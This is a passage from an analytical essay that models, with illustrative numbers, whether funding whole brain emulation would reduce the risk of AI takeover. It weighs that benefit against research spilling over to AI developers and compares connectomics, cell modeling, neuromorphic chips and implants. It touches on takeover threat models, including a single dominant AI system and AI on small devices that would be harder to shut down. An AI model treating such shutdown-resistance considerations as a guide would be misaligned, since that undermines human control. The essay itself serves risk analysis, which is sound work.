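Emulation could most plausibly come first if governments agreed to stop AI development at a level that was useful but not yet dangerous. The memo gives about a 1% chance that the world agrees to such a moratorium and emulations then prove useful.

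### What an extra chance of emulation is worth

The value of an emulation project depends mainly on two probabilities. Let w be the probability of a fast takeoff with one dominant system. Let Δp be the amount by which the project raises the chance that emulation arrives before AI far surpasses people. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that having emulation first would cut the risk of AI takeover by 30 percentage points in a fast takeoff with one dominant system, and by 5 points otherwise. Both figures are what remains after subtracting the danger from emulations themselves. The reduction in risk is then

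Gain = Δp × (w × 0.3 + (1 − w) × 0.05)

If Δp is 1% and w is 16%, the gain is 0.01 × (0.048 + 0.042) = 0.0009, or 0.09 percentage points. Doubling w to 32% raises it to 0.13 points. The table gives the gain in percentage points for other values, including those of the Hanson-like and Yudkowsky-like readers.

| Δp | w = 1.2% (Hanson-like) | w = 16% (original inputs) | w = 32% | w = 64% (Yudkowsky-like) |
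|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 1.05 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.021 |
| 0.003% | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 0.0004 | 0.0006 |

The two readers disagree about w by a factor of more than 50, but their gains differ only fourfold because emulation has some value even when no single system dominates. Plausible values of Δp differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so a funder would learn more from a better estimate of Δp than of w.

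The bottom row comes from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, which estimates that spending $100 million before human-level AI arrives would bring emulation forward by about 0.3 months. This matters only if a moratorium would otherwise have collapsed during those few days. If emulations take twelve months to build and the moratorium has the same chance of collapsing every month, the chance that the 0.3 months make the difference is highest when the moratorium's expected length is also twelve months. That maximum is 0.3 / (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. The memo uses 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal. Multiplying that by the 1% chance of a useful moratorium gives a Δp of 0.003%.

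A much larger program would raise Δp, but not in proportion to its size. The memo estimates that a billion dollars would bring emulation forward by only half a month, because AI would quickly redo most of the earlier work. But if a moratorium seemed likely to last for decades, emulation would have a realistic chance of coming first, and Δp could be thousands of times higher. Emulation research therefore makes much more sense alongside a moratorium than in place of one.

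### Setting the gain against spillover

Emulation research can also help AI developers before it produces an emulation. Suppose a project's partial results have a 10% chance of reaching AI developers in a usable form, and would then raise the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point. The expected harm is 0.1 percentage points. If Δp is 1%, whether the project is worth doing depends on w, because the harm is slightly larger than the gain when w is 16% and smaller when w is 32%. The project is worth doing in every column of the table if Δp is 5%, and in none if Δp is 0.1%.

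Even where the decision seems to depend on w, the effect of w may cancel out, because spillover is also more dangerous when one system could take over suddenly. Suppose partial results would raise the risk by 3 points in a fast takeoff with one dominant system and by 0.6 points otherwise. With the same 10% chance of spillover, the harm is about 0.10 points when w is 16% and 0.14 points when w is 32%. In both cases, the harm slightly exceeds the gain from a Δp of 1%.

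The 2026 memo instead measures spillover by how much sooner AI would arrive. It attributes about 3% of AI progress to neuroscience, and treats $100 million as about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant parts of the field. On those figures, the money would bring AI forward by about 0.8 days, or four days on the highest estimate. The memo calls this negligible, but the benefit is tiny too. If each year of delay in AI cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point (again a made-up number), losing 0.8 days would add about 0.002 points of risk, roughly seven times the gain of 0.0003 points.

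An average for all of neuroscience may also understate the danger of emulation research, because emulation researchers have to reproduce the processes that make people intelligent and most neuroscientists aren't trying to. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* argues that ordinary neuroscience is unlikely to yield dangerous results soon. It also allows that a race to finish an emulation might be worth trying if a company such as Flourish had already discovered the brain's most useful algorithms but not yet turned them into dangerous AI, since the emulation project would then have less left to reveal.

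### Connectomics, brain-inspired chips and implants

Connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, probably passes this test best. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* divides the brain into parts that learn, such as the cortex, and parts that supply drives, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. A map of the cortex mostly records what one brain has learned, much like the parameters of a trained AI model, and reveals less about how the brain learns. A map of the hypothalamus and brainstem could help explain where drives such as compassion come from, and so help developers build similar drives into AI.

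Complete maps of human brains would also improve emulation's chances. Even with them, the article expects brain-inspired AI to arrive before emulation, though perhaps only just before. With luck and good secrecy, emulations might have a few years without competition. The article's hope for human maps in the 2030s may be too optimistic, since a reader who works in connectomics thought even a mouse map would take roughly a decade. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* tentatively accepts that connectomics might be an exception to its argument.

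Cell modeling, which Hanson most wanted to speed up, is riskier, though some parts of it are riskier than others. According to the 2026 memo, researchers can probably model fast electrical signals, but the slow changes behind learning are much harder to model. Measuring these changes in lab-grown neurons would cost about $100 million for a million measurements and $5 billion to $10 billion for a hundred million, and nobody knows how many measurements researchers would need. The rules of learning are also what AI developers would most like to copy.

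A funder who worries about spillover could therefore support scanning and models of fast signals, and leave the rules of learning until last. This conflicts with Hanson's advice, because plenty of computers would be ready to run the models once someone completed them, so emulations could arrive suddenly. But spillover is more likely to matter, because it can do harm in any future where the research makes progress, while a sudden arrival is possible only in the few futures where emulation succeeds before AI makes it irrelevant. That favors leaving the rules of learning until last, unless a long moratorium on AI is in place.

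Brain-inspired chips do worse on the same test. Rager and Webster expect them to use less energy than today's processors, respond faster and take up less space, which suits small devices better than data centers. Emulation might benefit eventually, since its main hardware limit is memory and some of these chips store data next to the circuits that process it. But AI developers could use the chips immediately, so developing them would do little to help emulation come first. If powerful AI could run on small devices, it would be harder to shut down by cutting the power to a few buildings. More groups could also run it, which would make dominance by one system less likely but a gradual loss of control harder to prevent.

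At their present scale, brain-computer interfaces add almost nothing to the chance that emulation comes first, and they reveal little that AI developers could use. According to Schons, implanted electrodes usually record at most about 1,000 neurons at a time. A human brain has 86 billion, and recording each one 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion measurements every second. Funders can therefore judge implants by what they do for patients.
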